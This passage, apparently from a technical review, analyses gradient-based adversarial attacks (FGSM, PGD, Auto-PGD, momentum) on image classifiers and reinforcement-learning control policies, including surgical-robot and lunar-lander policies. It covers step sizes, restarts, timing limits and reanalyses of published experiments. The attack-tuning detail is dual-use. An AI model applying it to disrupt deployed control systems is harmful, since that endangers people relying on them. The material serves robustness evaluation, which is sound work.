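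They tested 12 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack, with up to 1,000 steps per image and α = ε/4. The attack found the same number of errors as ordinary PGD on every model, because stopping at a cycle skips only points it has already tried. It needed 90 to 96% fewer steps on eight models, 42% and 46% fewer on two, and less than 2% fewer on the other two. Both versions stopped as soon as the classifier got the image wrong, so the reduction comes from the images on which PGD failed.

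Successful attacks took a median of three steps on 11 of the 12 models and two on the other. On the eight models with the largest savings, a typical failed attack took 33 to 88 steps before the method stopped it. Checking for cycles would therefore save little in attacks of 10 or 20 steps. An attack on a policy with eight readings can reach far fewer points than an attack on an image classifier and may cycle sooner, but Doldo and colleagues tested only images. The method also needs the gradient at a point to be the same on every visit, which rules out losses based on freshly sampled actions.

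Cycling is one reason the last perturbation may not be the best. In the example above, seven steps end on the better point and eight end on the worse one. The difference in loss is trivial there, but it can be greater when a larger step crosses a sharper peak. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes an attack called Auto-PGD, which keeps the point with the highest loss so far and returns to it whenever it reduces its step size.

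Keeping the best point adds little computation, because calculating each gradient already produces the loss at that point, and only the final point needs an extra forward pass. But if the loss depends on sampled actions, the highest recorded loss may be high just by chance, so it's worth evaluating the leading candidates again, using the same samples for each.

### Random starts and restarts

With a random start, PGD does not rely on the gradient at the clean observation, which can be zero or misleading. A divergence loss, for example, has its minimum at the clean observation, so its gradient there is zero. A random start moves PGD off that point, as the added noise does in the Maximal Action Difference attack.

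PGD can also get stuck after a random start. In the first worked example, the loss is exactly 0.2 everywhere along the edge where δ₂ = 0.2. If PGD starts at (−0.15, 0.15) with α = 0.0714, the first step takes it to (−0.079, 0.2), where the slope in δ₁ is zero and the slope in δ₂ points out of the box. PGD stays there, with the same loss as FGSM. With this step size, about 22% of uniformly random starts get stuck on this edge. The others reach the best corner, though some need 11 steps.

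Restarts deal with this by running PGD from several random points and keeping the result with the highest loss. In this example, the chance that five independent starts all get stuck is about one in 2,000. More steps would not help, because they would leave a stuck run at the same point.

The benefit of restarts on images has varied. Mądry and colleagues attacked a handwritten-digit classifier they had trained against PGD. One run of 40 steps reduced its accuracy to 93.2%, one run of 100 steps to 91.8%, and 20 runs of 40 steps to 90.4%. Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD after each cycle, up to 500 steps in total, and the accuracy of seven classifiers fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses, so one run on those images was about as good as another.

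Restarts are slightly less useful against a policy than these figures suggest. Someone evaluating a classifier can count an image as broken if any of 20 runs fools the classifier, but someone attacking a policy must choose one perturbation at each time step before knowing its effect on the return, using only the surrogate loss as a guide.

"PGD" can refer to an attack with or without a random start. Mądry and colleagues use a random start, while Doldo and colleagues start from zero perturbation. Kim's library makes the random start optional, and Kim's example code turns it off. A random start makes the attack random, so the measured return can vary between runs even if the policy and environment are deterministic.

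### Momentum

Ordinary PGD forgets each gradient after using it. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, add the gradients up instead and take the sign of the running total:

$$m^{k+1}=\mu\,m^k+\frac{g^k}{\|g^k\|_1},\qquad \delta^{k+1}=\delta^k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m^{k+1}).$$

Dividing by $\|g^k\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps one steep gradient from outweighing the others. The factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and μ = 0 gives the ordinary method. Dong and colleagues wanted to steady the directions, get past poor local maxima, and find perturbations that would also work on models other than the one used to compute them.

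Momentum helped most with the last aim. On Inception v3, an image classifier, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images, and the iterative method succeeded on 100% with or without momentum. When Dong and colleagues tried the same perturbations on a different classifier, Inception v4, the success rates were 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for the plain iterative method and 48.8% with momentum. Plain iteration had fitted the perturbation too closely to the first model. These results give little reason to add momentum when the attacker has full access to the policy, although momentum could not have improved on the plain method's 100%.

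Momentum can also slow PGD down. In the first worked example with μ = 1, the two early positive gradients outweigh the first negative one, so the second coordinate keeps rising and the third step lands on FGSM's corner. PGD then reverses direction, but its loss is only 0.486 after seven steps, and it needs nine to reach 0.6.

Auto-PGD uses a milder form of momentum that adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new one. With cross-entropy as the loss, Croce and Hein found that it beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 image classifiers. Doldo and colleagues found that PGD beat Auto-PGD on five of seven newer models, by 7 to 11 percentage points on four of them. The average difference in Croce and Hein's tests was under one point, so these larger gaps may be due more to how Doldo and colleagues ran Auto-PGD than to momentum or step size.

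### K gradients at every time step

FGSM computes one gradient per time step, and PGD computes K, or K times the number of runs if it restarts. For 50 episodes of 400 time steps, FGSM computes 20,000 gradients, and PGD with 20 steps and five runs computes two million. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* measured 0.31 milliseconds per gradient for a small walking-robot policy. At that speed, FGSM takes about six seconds and PGD about ten minutes. An evaluator can easily use the slower attack because the simulator pauses until it finishes.

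A real environment keeps running while an attack computes its perturbation, which limits the number of steps K. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* measured the time left between two frames after the policy has computed and executed its action. Dividing this by the time needed for one FGSM perturbation gives a rough limit on K.

| Policy | One FGSM perturbation | Time available | Gradients that fit |
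|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 1.3 ms | 16.3 ms | 12 |
| Pong, PPO | 2.1 ms | 15.7 ms | 7 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d), PPO | 0.31 ms | 7.9 ms | 25 |
| Humanoid robot, PPO | 0.35 ms | 7.9 ms | 22 |

So a 20-step attack would be fast enough for the two robots but not for Pong, at least on the graphics card used in that 2021 experiment. The same paper argues that iterative attacks are unrealistic because they have to query the agent repeatedly and reset the environment, but white-box PGD has to do neither, since it can compute all its gradients on the attacker's own copy of the policy. The real constraint is time. The paper's alternative is to compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every observation. Adding it takes about 0.03 milliseconds per observation.

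Larger policies leave much less time for repeated steps. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, attacked three policies that used camera images to control a surgical robot operating on artificial tissue. They ran PGD from scratch on every image and used the perturbation from its final step. Attacking each image took 84 to 111 milliseconds for the fastest policy to attack, 3.1 to 3.3 seconds for the second and 4.6 to 5.3 seconds for the third. When the aim was only to disrupt the task, no policy completed it under PGD in ten trials per task. A network trained beforehand to produce a perturbation in one pass was just as disruptive and took 4 to 18 milliseconds, but it did not have to stay within the same perturbation budget.

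The delay also made PGD easier to notice. In an informal test, Jin and colleagues showed recordings of the attacks to nine students, who pressed a key when they noticed something wrong. On average, the students pressed the key after 1.8 seconds with PGD, because the video visibly slowed down, and after 6.3 seconds with a perturbation computed in advance.

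## How large should each step be relative to the budget?

In PGD, the step size α times the number of steps K limits how far the perturbation can travel, so short steps may leave part of the budget ε unused. PGD computes a new gradient only after each step, so long steps bring back FGSM's weakness of following one gradient too far. The relative step size α/ε and the reach Kα/ε describe the choice without units. The reach is the furthest a coordinate could travel without projection, as a multiple of the budget. For example, ten steps of ε/4 have a relative step size of 0.25 and a reach of 2.5.

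### Enough distance to cross the box

A coordinate that starts at the clean observation must travel ε to get to an edge of the box, which requires Kα ≥ ε, a reach of at least 1. A random start may put a coordinate next to one edge when the gradient points towards the other. Getting from any start to either edge therefore requires Kα ≥ 2ε, a reach of at least 2.

Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, used the smallest step size that would let every pixel reach every permitted value in 40 steps. They set α to ε/40 without a random start and to 2ε/40 with one.

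A reach below 2 weakens a random start gradually. Suppose the loss is linear, so that no gradient entry ever changes sign. The distance from a random start to the edge that the gradient favours is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2ε. With a reach of $r\le 2$, a fraction $r/2$ of the coordinates get there, and PGD's average gain in loss, as a share of FGSM's, is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac r2\right)^2 .$$

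Ten steps of ε/10 have a reach of 1, so from a random start they would increase a linear loss by 75% as much as FGSM on average, while using ten times the computation. From the clean observation, the same ten steps would match FGSM exactly.

One of the best-known settings has a reach below 2. Mądry and colleagues attacked their digit classifier with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, from a random start, for a reach of 1.33. At that reach, the formula gives 89% of FGSM's gain. Brightness limits reduce the problem for digits, because a pure black pixel can only get brighter. Its permitted interval is ε wide instead of 2ε, and 40 steps of 0.01 can cross it. Most sensor readings have no such limit nearby, so an attack on the lander's velocity reading would need to be able to cross the full 2ε.

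### Room for changes of direction

A reach of 2 is enough only if the gradient keeps pointing the same way. When Mądry and colleagues tested their classifiers at many budgets, they used 100 steps of size 2.5ε/100, for a total distance of 2.5ε. The first 2ε lets the perturbation reach the boundary from any starting point, and the remaining 0.5ε lets it move along the boundary. For K steps, the rule becomes α = 2.5ε/K. They gave this reason for the rule but reported no comparison with other multiples, such as 2 or 5.

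A short calculation shows how much disagreement between gradients the rule tolerates. Let $f$ be the fraction of steps that move a coordinate towards a particular edge, while the rest move it away. Ignoring clipping, a coordinate that starts at the centre ends $K\alpha(2f-1)$ closer to that edge. It arrives if

$$f\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(1+\frac{\varepsilon}{K\alpha}\right).$$

With α = ε/K, every step has to agree. With α = 2.5ε/K, 70% of them do.

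Clipping also makes the order of the steps matter. Once a coordinate is at either edge of its allowed range, further steps toward that edge have no effect. Extra steps toward the correct edge therefore give no protection against a late step in the wrong direction, which moves the coordinate away from that edge by α.

PGD can miss the maximum if its steps cover too little total distance, as the earlier two-coordinate loss, $2\delta_1+\delta_2-10\,\delta_1\delta_2$ with ε = 0.2, shows. With seven steps of 2.5ε/7, PGD found the maximum of 0.6. With seven steps of ε/7, the second coordinate rises for four steps before its gradient turns negative, which leaves only three steps to lower it. PGD ends at (0.2, 0.029) with a loss of 0.37. This is better than FGSM's 0.2, but PGD would need another eight steps of the same size to reach the maximum.

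A reach of exactly 1 can be useful to an attacker who wants changes to an image to go unnoticed. *PGD-Imp* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks for the smallest perturbation that still fools the classifier. The step size varies, but the steps add up to exactly ε, so a pixel whose gradient changes sign even once can't reach the edge of the budget.

In a test with 100 steps and a budget ε of two brightness levels, ordinary PGD fooled an image classifier every time, with perturbations that had an average Euclidean length of 2.44. Limiting the step sizes so that they added up to ε reduced the average length to 1.75, and the attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. But this limit is a disadvantage for an attacker who wants the highest loss within a given budget.

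### Curvature sets an upper limit

The longest useful step depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Let $g$ be the gradient at the current point, $s=\mathrm{sign}(g)$, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Without clipping, one step changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,s^\top H s ,$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. No entry of $s$ is larger than 1 in absolute value, so $s^\top H s$ can't be lower than minus the sum of the absolute entries of $H$. To this order of approximation, the step is sure to raise the loss if

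$$\alpha<\frac{2\,\|g\|_1}{\sum_{i,j}|H_{ij}|}.$$

For the two-coordinate loss at the clean observation, $\|g\|_1$ is 3 and the absolute values of the entries of $H$ add up to 20, so the limit is 0.3. FGSM's step of 0.2 is below this limit and raises the loss. With a budget of 0.4, FGSM's step would exceed the limit and lower the loss from 0 to −0.4. With the same budget, PGD with seven steps of 2.5ε/7, or about 0.143, would take a first step below the limit and end at (0.4, −0.4), where the loss is 2.

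The budget ε doesn't appear in the limit at all. A rule such as ε/4 or ε/10 therefore can't be right for every budget, since it lengthens the step as ε grows while the curvature at the clean observation stays the same. Combining the limit with a reach of 2 gives a condition on the number of steps:

$$K>\frac{\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}|H_{ij}|}{\|g\|_1}.$$

If the curvature is similar across the larger box, doubling the budget calls for twice as many steps of the same length. Using many steps can take a lot of computation. Doldo and colleagues note that attacking every image in the ImageNet test set with 1,000 steps takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training on ImageNet.

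Steps within the limit are guaranteed to work, but longer steps often work too. If the entries of $H$ have equal size and random signs, most of them cancel in $s^\top Hs$. Its typical value is then about 6 times smaller than the worst case for the lander's eight readings, and about 20,000 times smaller for an Atari policy's 28,224 inputs. If $s^\top Hs$ is positive, a longer step is better, as far as this approximation holds.

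The slope of a piecewise linear network changes abruptly at the borders between pieces. A Hessian computed at one point would miss those borders, so a small measured curvature doesn't prove that a long step is safe. The Hessian for an Atari policy would also have nearly 800 million entries. It is much easier to record the loss after each step and check how often it rises.

Near a maximum inside the box, any fixed step eventually becomes too long. In the other earlier example, $2\delta_1+\delta_2-5\delta_2^2$, only $\delta_2$ can still move once $\delta_1$ has reached its edge. The limit on its step is $2\,|0.1-\delta_2|$, twice its distance from the peak, so PGD needs shorter steps as it gets closer. The following results come from running seven steps on each loss and keeping the best point.

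| Step size | Best loss found when the maximum (0.6) is at a corner | Best loss found when the maximum (0.45) is not at a corner |
|---|---|---|
| ε/7 | 0.37 | 0.449 |
| 2.5ε/7 | 0.6 | 0.446 |
| ε | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2ε | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The short step falls more than a third short of the maximum on the first loss and gains almost nothing on the second. The two longest steps easily reach the corner but do no better than FGSM when the maximum lies elsewhere. These losses are invented and have only two coordinates, so they show what can happen but not how often.

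### Tests on image classifiers

Croce and Hein (2020) ran the most direct test of fixed step sizes in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. To compare PGD fairly with their own attack, which has no step size, they ran 150 steps of PGD with step sizes of ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/75. The targets were classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, some of them trained to resist attack. For each step size, they plotted the best of ten random starts. Under an L-infinity budget, ε/10 did best on average. The best choices were ε/4 for L2 and ε/2 for L1.

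Even the shortest step in this test has a reach of 2, so the attack could cross the box with any of the six step sizes. The differences must come from how well the attack followed the changing gradient and explored the box at each step size. The 2.5ε/K rule would have given a step of ε/60, one sixth of the step that did best.

An average can hide large differences between models. At ε = 8/255, Croce and Hein also attacked a classifier of small photographs that other researchers had proposed as a defence. With the classifier's original output scores, steps of ε/10 and ε/2 both left accuracy at 90.2%, because the cross-entropy gradient had rounded to zero. After they divided the scores by a million, accuracy under attack was 12.9% with a step of ε/10 and 2.5% with ε/2. The gradient can also round to zero when Q-values are widely separated, and no choice of α helps in either case.

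Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, arrived at longer steps by a rough theoretical argument. They had noticed that some standard step sizes left their perturbations well short of the budget. They therefore treated the gradient's signs as coin flips, an assumption they call almost certainly false but useful for a rough calculation. After K random steps, a coordinate is typically about α√K from where it started. Setting this distance equal to ε gives

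$$\alpha=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt K},$$

which corresponds to a reach of √K. The two rules are close for short attacks and move apart for long ones.

| Steps K | 2.5ε/K | ε/√K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25ε | 0.32ε |
| 20 | 0.125ε | 0.22ε |
| 100 | 0.025ε | 0.1ε |
| 150 | 0.017ε | 0.082ε |

At 150 steps, ε/√K is close to ε/10, the step size that did best in Croce and Hein's test, which gives the rule some support. For an attack of 10 or 20 steps, the two rules differ by less than a factor of two, and the image experiments give little reason to prefer either.

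The version that Godfrey and colleagues used under an L-infinity budget is less convincing. It doubles the step for safety but divides it by a number that grows slowly with the number of coordinates, about 4.36 for their largest images. With their 16 steps, α is 0.115ε, shorter than the 0.156ε that the 2.5ε/K rule gives. Their formula gives a longer step than that rule only when the attack takes more than about 30 steps.

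The division comes from calculating when the furthest coordinate reaches the edge of the box. A strong L-infinity attack usually needs most coordinates at the edge, but under the coin-flip assumption a typical coordinate would end less than halfway there. Their projection also shrinks the whole perturbation when any coordinate leaves the box, instead of clipping only that coordinate. The plain ε/√K is therefore the safer choice for ordinary PGD.

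### Starting at 2ε and halving

Auto-PGD, the attack that Croce and Hein designed to remove the need for a fixed step size, begins with α = 2ε. Before momentum and clipping, a step of this length carries a coordinate from one edge of the box to the other, so the attack first moves between distant regions. It then considers halving α at set checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

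1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The first condition detects a step that is too long for the local curvature, without computing second derivatives. The second detects cycles and stalled runs. If the attack halves α at every checkpoint, the step falls to ε/64 by step 93 and to ε/128 for the last step.

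Croce and Hein compared this schedule with momentum PGD at fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100, for up to 1,000 steps, on four classifiers trained to resist attack. At every step size, the fixed-step runs tended to level off below the highest loss. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss with both 25 and 1,000 steps. Very short fixed steps kept raising the loss for longer than larger ones but did not end with better results.

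In their larger comparison on 43 classifiers, a step of ε/4 with momentum was most often the best fixed setting. When used to maximize cross-entropy, it left an average accuracy of 54.84%, compared with 54.00% for Auto-PGD, which adapts the step. When the same fixed setting was used to increase the gap between the best wrong score and the correct score instead, accuracy fell to 50.42%. Changing the loss therefore lowered accuracy about five times as much as adapting the step. An evaluator with time for only one improvement should probably try a second loss before tuning α.

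Auto-PGD lost to a fixed step mainly on classifiers where the best fixed step was 2ε. Croce and Hein attribute this to gradient masking, in which harmful perturbations exist but the gradient is a poor guide to them. Long steps may help there because they sample distant points instead of following the local slope.

None of these tests involved a control policy. Auto-PGD's checkpoints would also be very close together in a short attack. With 10 steps, they would come at steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, so from step 6 on, a single step that failed to raise the loss would halve α. The attack might then stop moving before it had found a good direction.

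### Settings in published attacks

Nie and colleagues used PGD with α = ε/10 and K = 10, starting from the clean observation, on four classic control tasks including Lunar Lander. This gives a reach of exactly 1. They kept the same setting for Atari games and ProcGen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The next table compares this setting with their one-step attack from a random start and with settings from attacks on image classifiers. Its last column gives the share of steps that must go in the same direction to move a coordinate from the centre to an edge, ignoring clipping.

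| Attack | α/ε | K | Reach | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control policies** | | | | |
| Nie and colleagues, classic control | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Nie and colleagues, Atari and ProcGen | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 100% |
| Nie and colleagues, one step from a random start, Atari | 4.8 to 19 | 1 | 4.8 to 19 | not applicable |
| **Image classifiers** | | | | |
| Kurakin and colleagues, ε of 8 levels | 0.125 | 10 | 1.25 | 90% |
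| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 0.033 | 40 | 1.33 | 88% |
| Mądry and colleagues, photographs, in training | 0.25 | 7 | 1.75 | 79% |
| Mądry and colleagues, photographs, hardest test | 0.25 | 20 | 5 | 60% |
| Mądry and colleagues, range of budgets | 0.025 | 100 | 2.5 | 70% |
| Godfrey and colleagues, large images | 0.115 | 16 | 1.8 | 77% |
| Croce and Hein, fixed-step PGD | 0.1 | 150 | 15 | 53% |
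| Doldo and colleagues | 0.25 | up to 1,000 | up to 250 | 50% |

The first two rows and Croce and Hein's row have the same relative step size but very different reach. If a 10-step attack copies ε/10 from a 150-step attack, it can move a reading by the full ε only if every step goes in the same direction. If the gradient for one of the lander's readings points one way on eight steps and the other way on two, the reading ends 0.6ε from its original value. FGSM would have moved it by the full ε, though perhaps in the wrong direction.

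With ten steps, the 2.5ε/K rule would give α = ε/4. This requires no extra gradient computations and lets a coordinate reach the edge of the budget even if three of the ten steps move it in the opposite direction. Nie and colleagues applied the same attack to every policy they trained for the classic tasks, so their step size doesn't obviously favour one of them. It may still make all of them look more robust than they are, especially those whose gradients change sign often. They also ran 30-step PGD at larger budgets on Atari and ProcGen. With a step size of ε/10, those steps could cover a total distance of 3ε, but they list only the number of steps, not the step size.

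The figures for their one-step attack are based on the assumption that its stated step size of 0.375 is in pixel units, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The budgets (ε) ranged from 5/255 to 20/255, so a step that large overshoots the allowed range from any starting point, and clipping then puts every pixel with a non-zero gradient on an edge of that range. If 0.375 were instead a fraction of ε, the step would often stop short of the edge.

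In the two rows for photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 50.0% with seven steps to 45.8% with twenty. On a linear loss, an attack with a random start and a reach of 1.75 already obtains 98% of the possible gain, so extra reach alone explains little of the fall. The thirteen extra steps probably helped because the gradients kept changing direction.

### A fixed step distorts a comparison of budgets

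Evaluators often attack a policy at several budgets and plot its return against the budget ε. If they keep the step size α and the number of steps K fixed, the strength of the search changes with the budget. For example, an evaluator might attack an Atari policy at a range of budgets, always using ten steps of 2/255, the step size Mądry and colleagues used for photographs.

| Budget ε | α/ε | Reach | Agreement needed |
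|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 3/255 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 58% |
| 5/255 | 0.4 | 4 | 63% |
| 10/255 | 0.2 | 2 | 75% |
| 15/255 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 88% |
| 20/255 | 0.1 | 1 | 100% |
| 30/255 | 0.067 | 0.67 | out of reach |

At the smallest budget, PGD can only move a pixel between the edges of its allowed range. As the budget grows, pixels have less room to change direction. Beyond 20/255, no pixel that starts at its clean value can use the whole budget, so the plotted return would level off there even if the policy were becoming more vulnerable.

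The same problem occurs with sensor readings. Ten steps of 0.01 from the clean observation move a normalised reading by at most 0.1, so PGD would produce identical perturbations at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2. A random start would hide the problem without solving it, because when the steps total 0.67ε, PGD with a random start obtains on average only 56% of FGSM's gain on a linear loss.

Scaling α with ε, as Nie and colleagues did, keeps the reach constant, but their step grows from 0.002 at ε = 0.02 to 0.02 at ε = 0.2, and the larger steps can exceed the curvature limit. If an evaluator finds that steps of 0.01 reliably raise the loss, it is safer to keep α at 0.01 and set K = 2.5ε/α, which gives 5 steps at the smallest of these budgets and 50 at the largest. Running 50 steps of ε/20 at every budget is simpler and also keeps α at or below 0.01, but it computes ten times as many gradients as necessary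 at the smallest budget.

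## Which attack does more damage to control policies in experiments?

A higher surrogate loss does not necessarily mean a lower return, so only experiments can show which attack hurts a policy more. Few papers run FGSM and PGD on the same policy with the same budget. FGSM does more damage in some of their results, and PGD does more in others. None of the policies in this section was attacked during training.

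### Atari games and a deceptive target

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) contains the oldest comparison, which also has the most pairs. The researchers trained policies for Qbert, Pong, Space Invaders and BeamRider with DQN, PPO and A2C (a close relative of A3C), then attacked them with either one FGSM step or ten PGD steps within an L2 budget. They averaged each score over five episodes.

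The budget ranged from 0.001 to 0.014, depending on the game and the training algorithm. The paper's step formula multiplies the budget by the square root of the number of pixels, so the budget is roughly the typical change per pixel. The paper does not give PGD's step size, so it is unknown how far PGD could move an observation.

They ran both attacks with up to four losses. Three resemble losses from earlier attacks: the critic's Q-value, cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the clean policy. The fourth is their own and works in two stages:

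1. The attacker trains a "deceptive" policy on the same game with the reward reversed, so that it learns to score as badly as possible.
2. At every time step, the attacker looks for a perturbation that brings the victim's action probabilities close to those of the deceptive policy.

The second stage is an ordinary targeted attack, but its target reflects later consequences because the deceptive policy has already learned which actions lead to a low score. On Qbert, the average scores under attack were as follows.

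| Loss | DQN, FGSM | DQN, PGD | A2C, FGSM | A2C, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's Q-value | 192.5 | 157.5 | 168 | 437 |
| Cross-entropy | 275 | 210 | 193 | 412 |
| KL divergence from the clean policy | 246.3 | 237.5 | 156 | 341 |
| Closeness to the deceptive policy | 193.8 | 13.8 | 47 | 301 |

With every loss function, PGD did more damage to the DQN policy and FGSM did more damage to the A2C policy. The budgets were nearly the same, 0.007 for DQN and 0.006 for A2C. Without an attack, DQN scored 9,402 and A2C scored 13,564. Every attack in the table removed at least 96% of the policy's score, so the two methods differed only in how much of the last few percent they left.

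The KL row is odd because, with this loss, a single step from the clean observation should do nothing. Yet FGSM cut the DQN policy's score to 246, while random noise left it at 7,380. The attack must have started slightly away from the clean observation or scaled a tiny rounding error in the gradient up to a full-sized step.

The Atari scores that Qiaoben and colleagues report give little support to their conclusion that PGD is "generally" stronger than FGSM. Of the 40 pairs of scores, PGD has the lower score in 18 and FGSM in 17. The other five are ties in Pong, where the policy was already losing 21 to 0. PGD leads by 10 pairs to 5 on DQN and by 4 to 3 on PPO, but trails by 4 to 9 on A2C.

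Many of these gaps are probably noise. If the stated spreads are standard deviations over five episodes, the gap exceeds twice its standard error in only 13 pairs. FGSM does more damage in eight of these and PGD in five. This count is rough because the number of episodes may not have been five. Qbert awards points in multiples of 25, so an average over five episodes would be a multiple of 5, but one stated average is 13.8.

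Four of PGD's five clear wins come from the deceptive policy loss. With that loss on the DQN policies, the BeamRider score was 308 under FGSM and 6.6 under PGD, and the Space Invaders score was 47 under FGSM and 0 under PGD. With the other three losses, PGD's ten steps brought no consistent benefit: PGD did more damage than FGSM in 12 pairs and less in 14. So the summary fits the deceptive policy loss on DQN policies much better than it fits the experiment as a whole.

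### Fifty steps that do less than one

Duan and colleagues used much smaller observations and many more episodes. Their policies, trained with TRPO, use lidar and motion-sensor readings to set a simulated car's speed and steering angle. The three tasks are to reach a goal, follow a circle, or press buttons while avoiding hazards.

The attacks had an L-infinity budget of 0.1. PGD took steps of 2/255, about 0.0078, which gives a relative step size of 0.078 and a reach of 3.9 with 50 steps or 7.8 with 100. Either reach is enough to cross the box from any starting point. Duan and colleagues do not state the size of FGSM's single step, but it is presumably the full 0.1. They measured the average reward over 1,000 episodes in three independent experiments, and the table gives the spread after each average.

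| Attack | Steps | Goal | Circle | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.04 ± 0.22 | 42.14 ± 0.02 | 9.15 ± 0.34 |
| FGSM | 1 | 23.06 ± 0.25 | 40.89 ± 0.01 | 7.48 ± 0.80 |
| PGD | 50 | 24.64 ± 0.36 | 41.39 ± 0.06 | 8.45 ± 0.43 |
| PGD | 100 | 22.96 ± 0.60 | 40.89 ± 0.06 | 6.97 ± 0.45 |
| PGD, KL divergence | 50 | 20.34 ± 1.31 | 33.87 ± 0.08 | 6.55 ± 0.82 |
| PGD, KL divergence | 100 | 20.65 ± 0.51 | 33.75 ± 0.10 | 6.95 ± 0.58 |
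| PGD, Bhattacharyya distance | 50 | 20.07 ± 0.45 | 33.35 ± 0.04 | 5.93 ± 0.76 |
| PGD, Bhattacharyya distance | 100 | 19.97 ± 0.81 | 33.47 ± 0.08 | 5.38 ± 0.31 |

On all three tasks, 50-step PGD removed only about half as much reward as FGSM. This difference is far larger than the spread between experiments on Goal and Circle, but it's less certain on Button, where FGSM's result varied by 0.8. With 100 steps, which take 100 gradients compared with FGSM's one, PGD roughly matched FGSM on Goal and Circle and removed slightly more reward on Button, by less than the spread.

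In the first three attacks, the loss depends on individual sampled actions. Replacing it with a divergence between whole action distributions lowered the reward more than doubling the steps did. At 50 steps, the KL divergence lowered the reward by a further 4.3 on Goal, 7.5 on Circle and 1.9 on Button, while doubling the steps with the original loss lowered it by 1.7, 0.5 and 1.5. With a divergence, going from 50 to 100 steps made no consistent difference.

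Adding momentum to the original loss also strengthened the attack. With 50 steps, it reduced the reward to 21.69, 40.12 and 7.16, lower than FGSM and plain PGD on every task. Momentum had mainly helped perturbations transfer to other models in attacks on image classifiers, but here it helped an attacker with full access to the policy, perhaps because adding gradients together averages out some of the noise from sampling actions.

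The algorithm printed for the Bhattacharyya results adds the clipped perturbation to the already perturbed observation instead of the clean one, which would let the attack exceed its budget. This is probably a misprint, but it leaves a small doubt about those results. The KL results support nearly the same conclusion without relying on that algorithm.

### Two landers, two winners

Mohan and colleagues compared the attacks on the lunar lander. They attacked DQN and PPO policies on the version with four discrete actions, and a policy trained with SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm for continuous actions) on a version with variable engine thrust. PGD took ten steps of ε/10, so its reach was exactly 1.

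The experiments used 40 episodes with each of three random seeds at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. Each attack's score is the area under the curve of average return against budget, divided by the area for the same policy without an attack. A score of 1 means the attack had no effect on average. The score can exceed 1 if the attack helps the policy, or fall below 0 if the returns become negative enough.

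| Policy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, discrete actions | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 1.282 | 1.428 |
| SAC, continuous actions | 0.967 | 0.590 |

FGSM did more damage than PGD to DQN, but PGD did far more damage to SAC. The area figures include the small budgets, so they understate the damage at the largest one. If the return fell linearly as the budget grew, then at ε = 0.05 DQN would lose 41% of its return under FGSM and 30% under PGD, while SAC would lose 7% under FGSM and 82% under PGD.

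The PPO results are weak evidence about either attack. The policy's best average in training was 122.5 points, well short of the 200 that count as a solution, and both attacks apparently improved its performance. Mohan and colleagues reject the idea that the policy is robust and suggest that small perturbations act as helpful noise on a weak policy. Dividing by the policy's low return without an attack also makes any change look larger.

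The choice of norm affects the SAC result. According to the paper, attacks on continuous policies use an L2 limit. But its only formula for FGSM is the sign step, which belongs to an L-infinity limit, and the documentation for Mohan and colleagues' software lists both norms for both attacks. So the only evidence that the SAC attacks used L2 is one sentence in the paper.

If that sentence is right, FGSM and PGD had the same L2 budget and the comparison is fair. If FGSM instead took the printed sign step, its perturbation was up to 2.83 times as long as PGD's, and PGD still did more damage. The comparison would have favoured PGD only if FGSM was limited by L2 and PGD by L-infinity, and nothing in the paper suggests that. PGD's lead on SAC therefore probably doesn't come from a larger budget. The DQN and SAC figures are harder to compare with each other because the norms differ.

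Mohan and colleagues do not report the spread of their results. For SAC, a gap of 0.377 over 120 episodes per budget is unlikely to be due to chance. The DQN gap of 0.055 could be due to chance, because a single lander crash can lower the score by a few hundred points. They also appear to have tested only one trained policy per algorithm, so the attacks might rank differently on another DQN policy.

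In the same comparison on a simulated motorway, the attacks had almost no effect. The DQN policy scored 0.969 under FGSM and 0.989 under PGD, and the PPO and SAC policies stayed between 1.000 and 1.004 under both. The damage was too small to show which attack is more harmful.

### Lower reward or more danger

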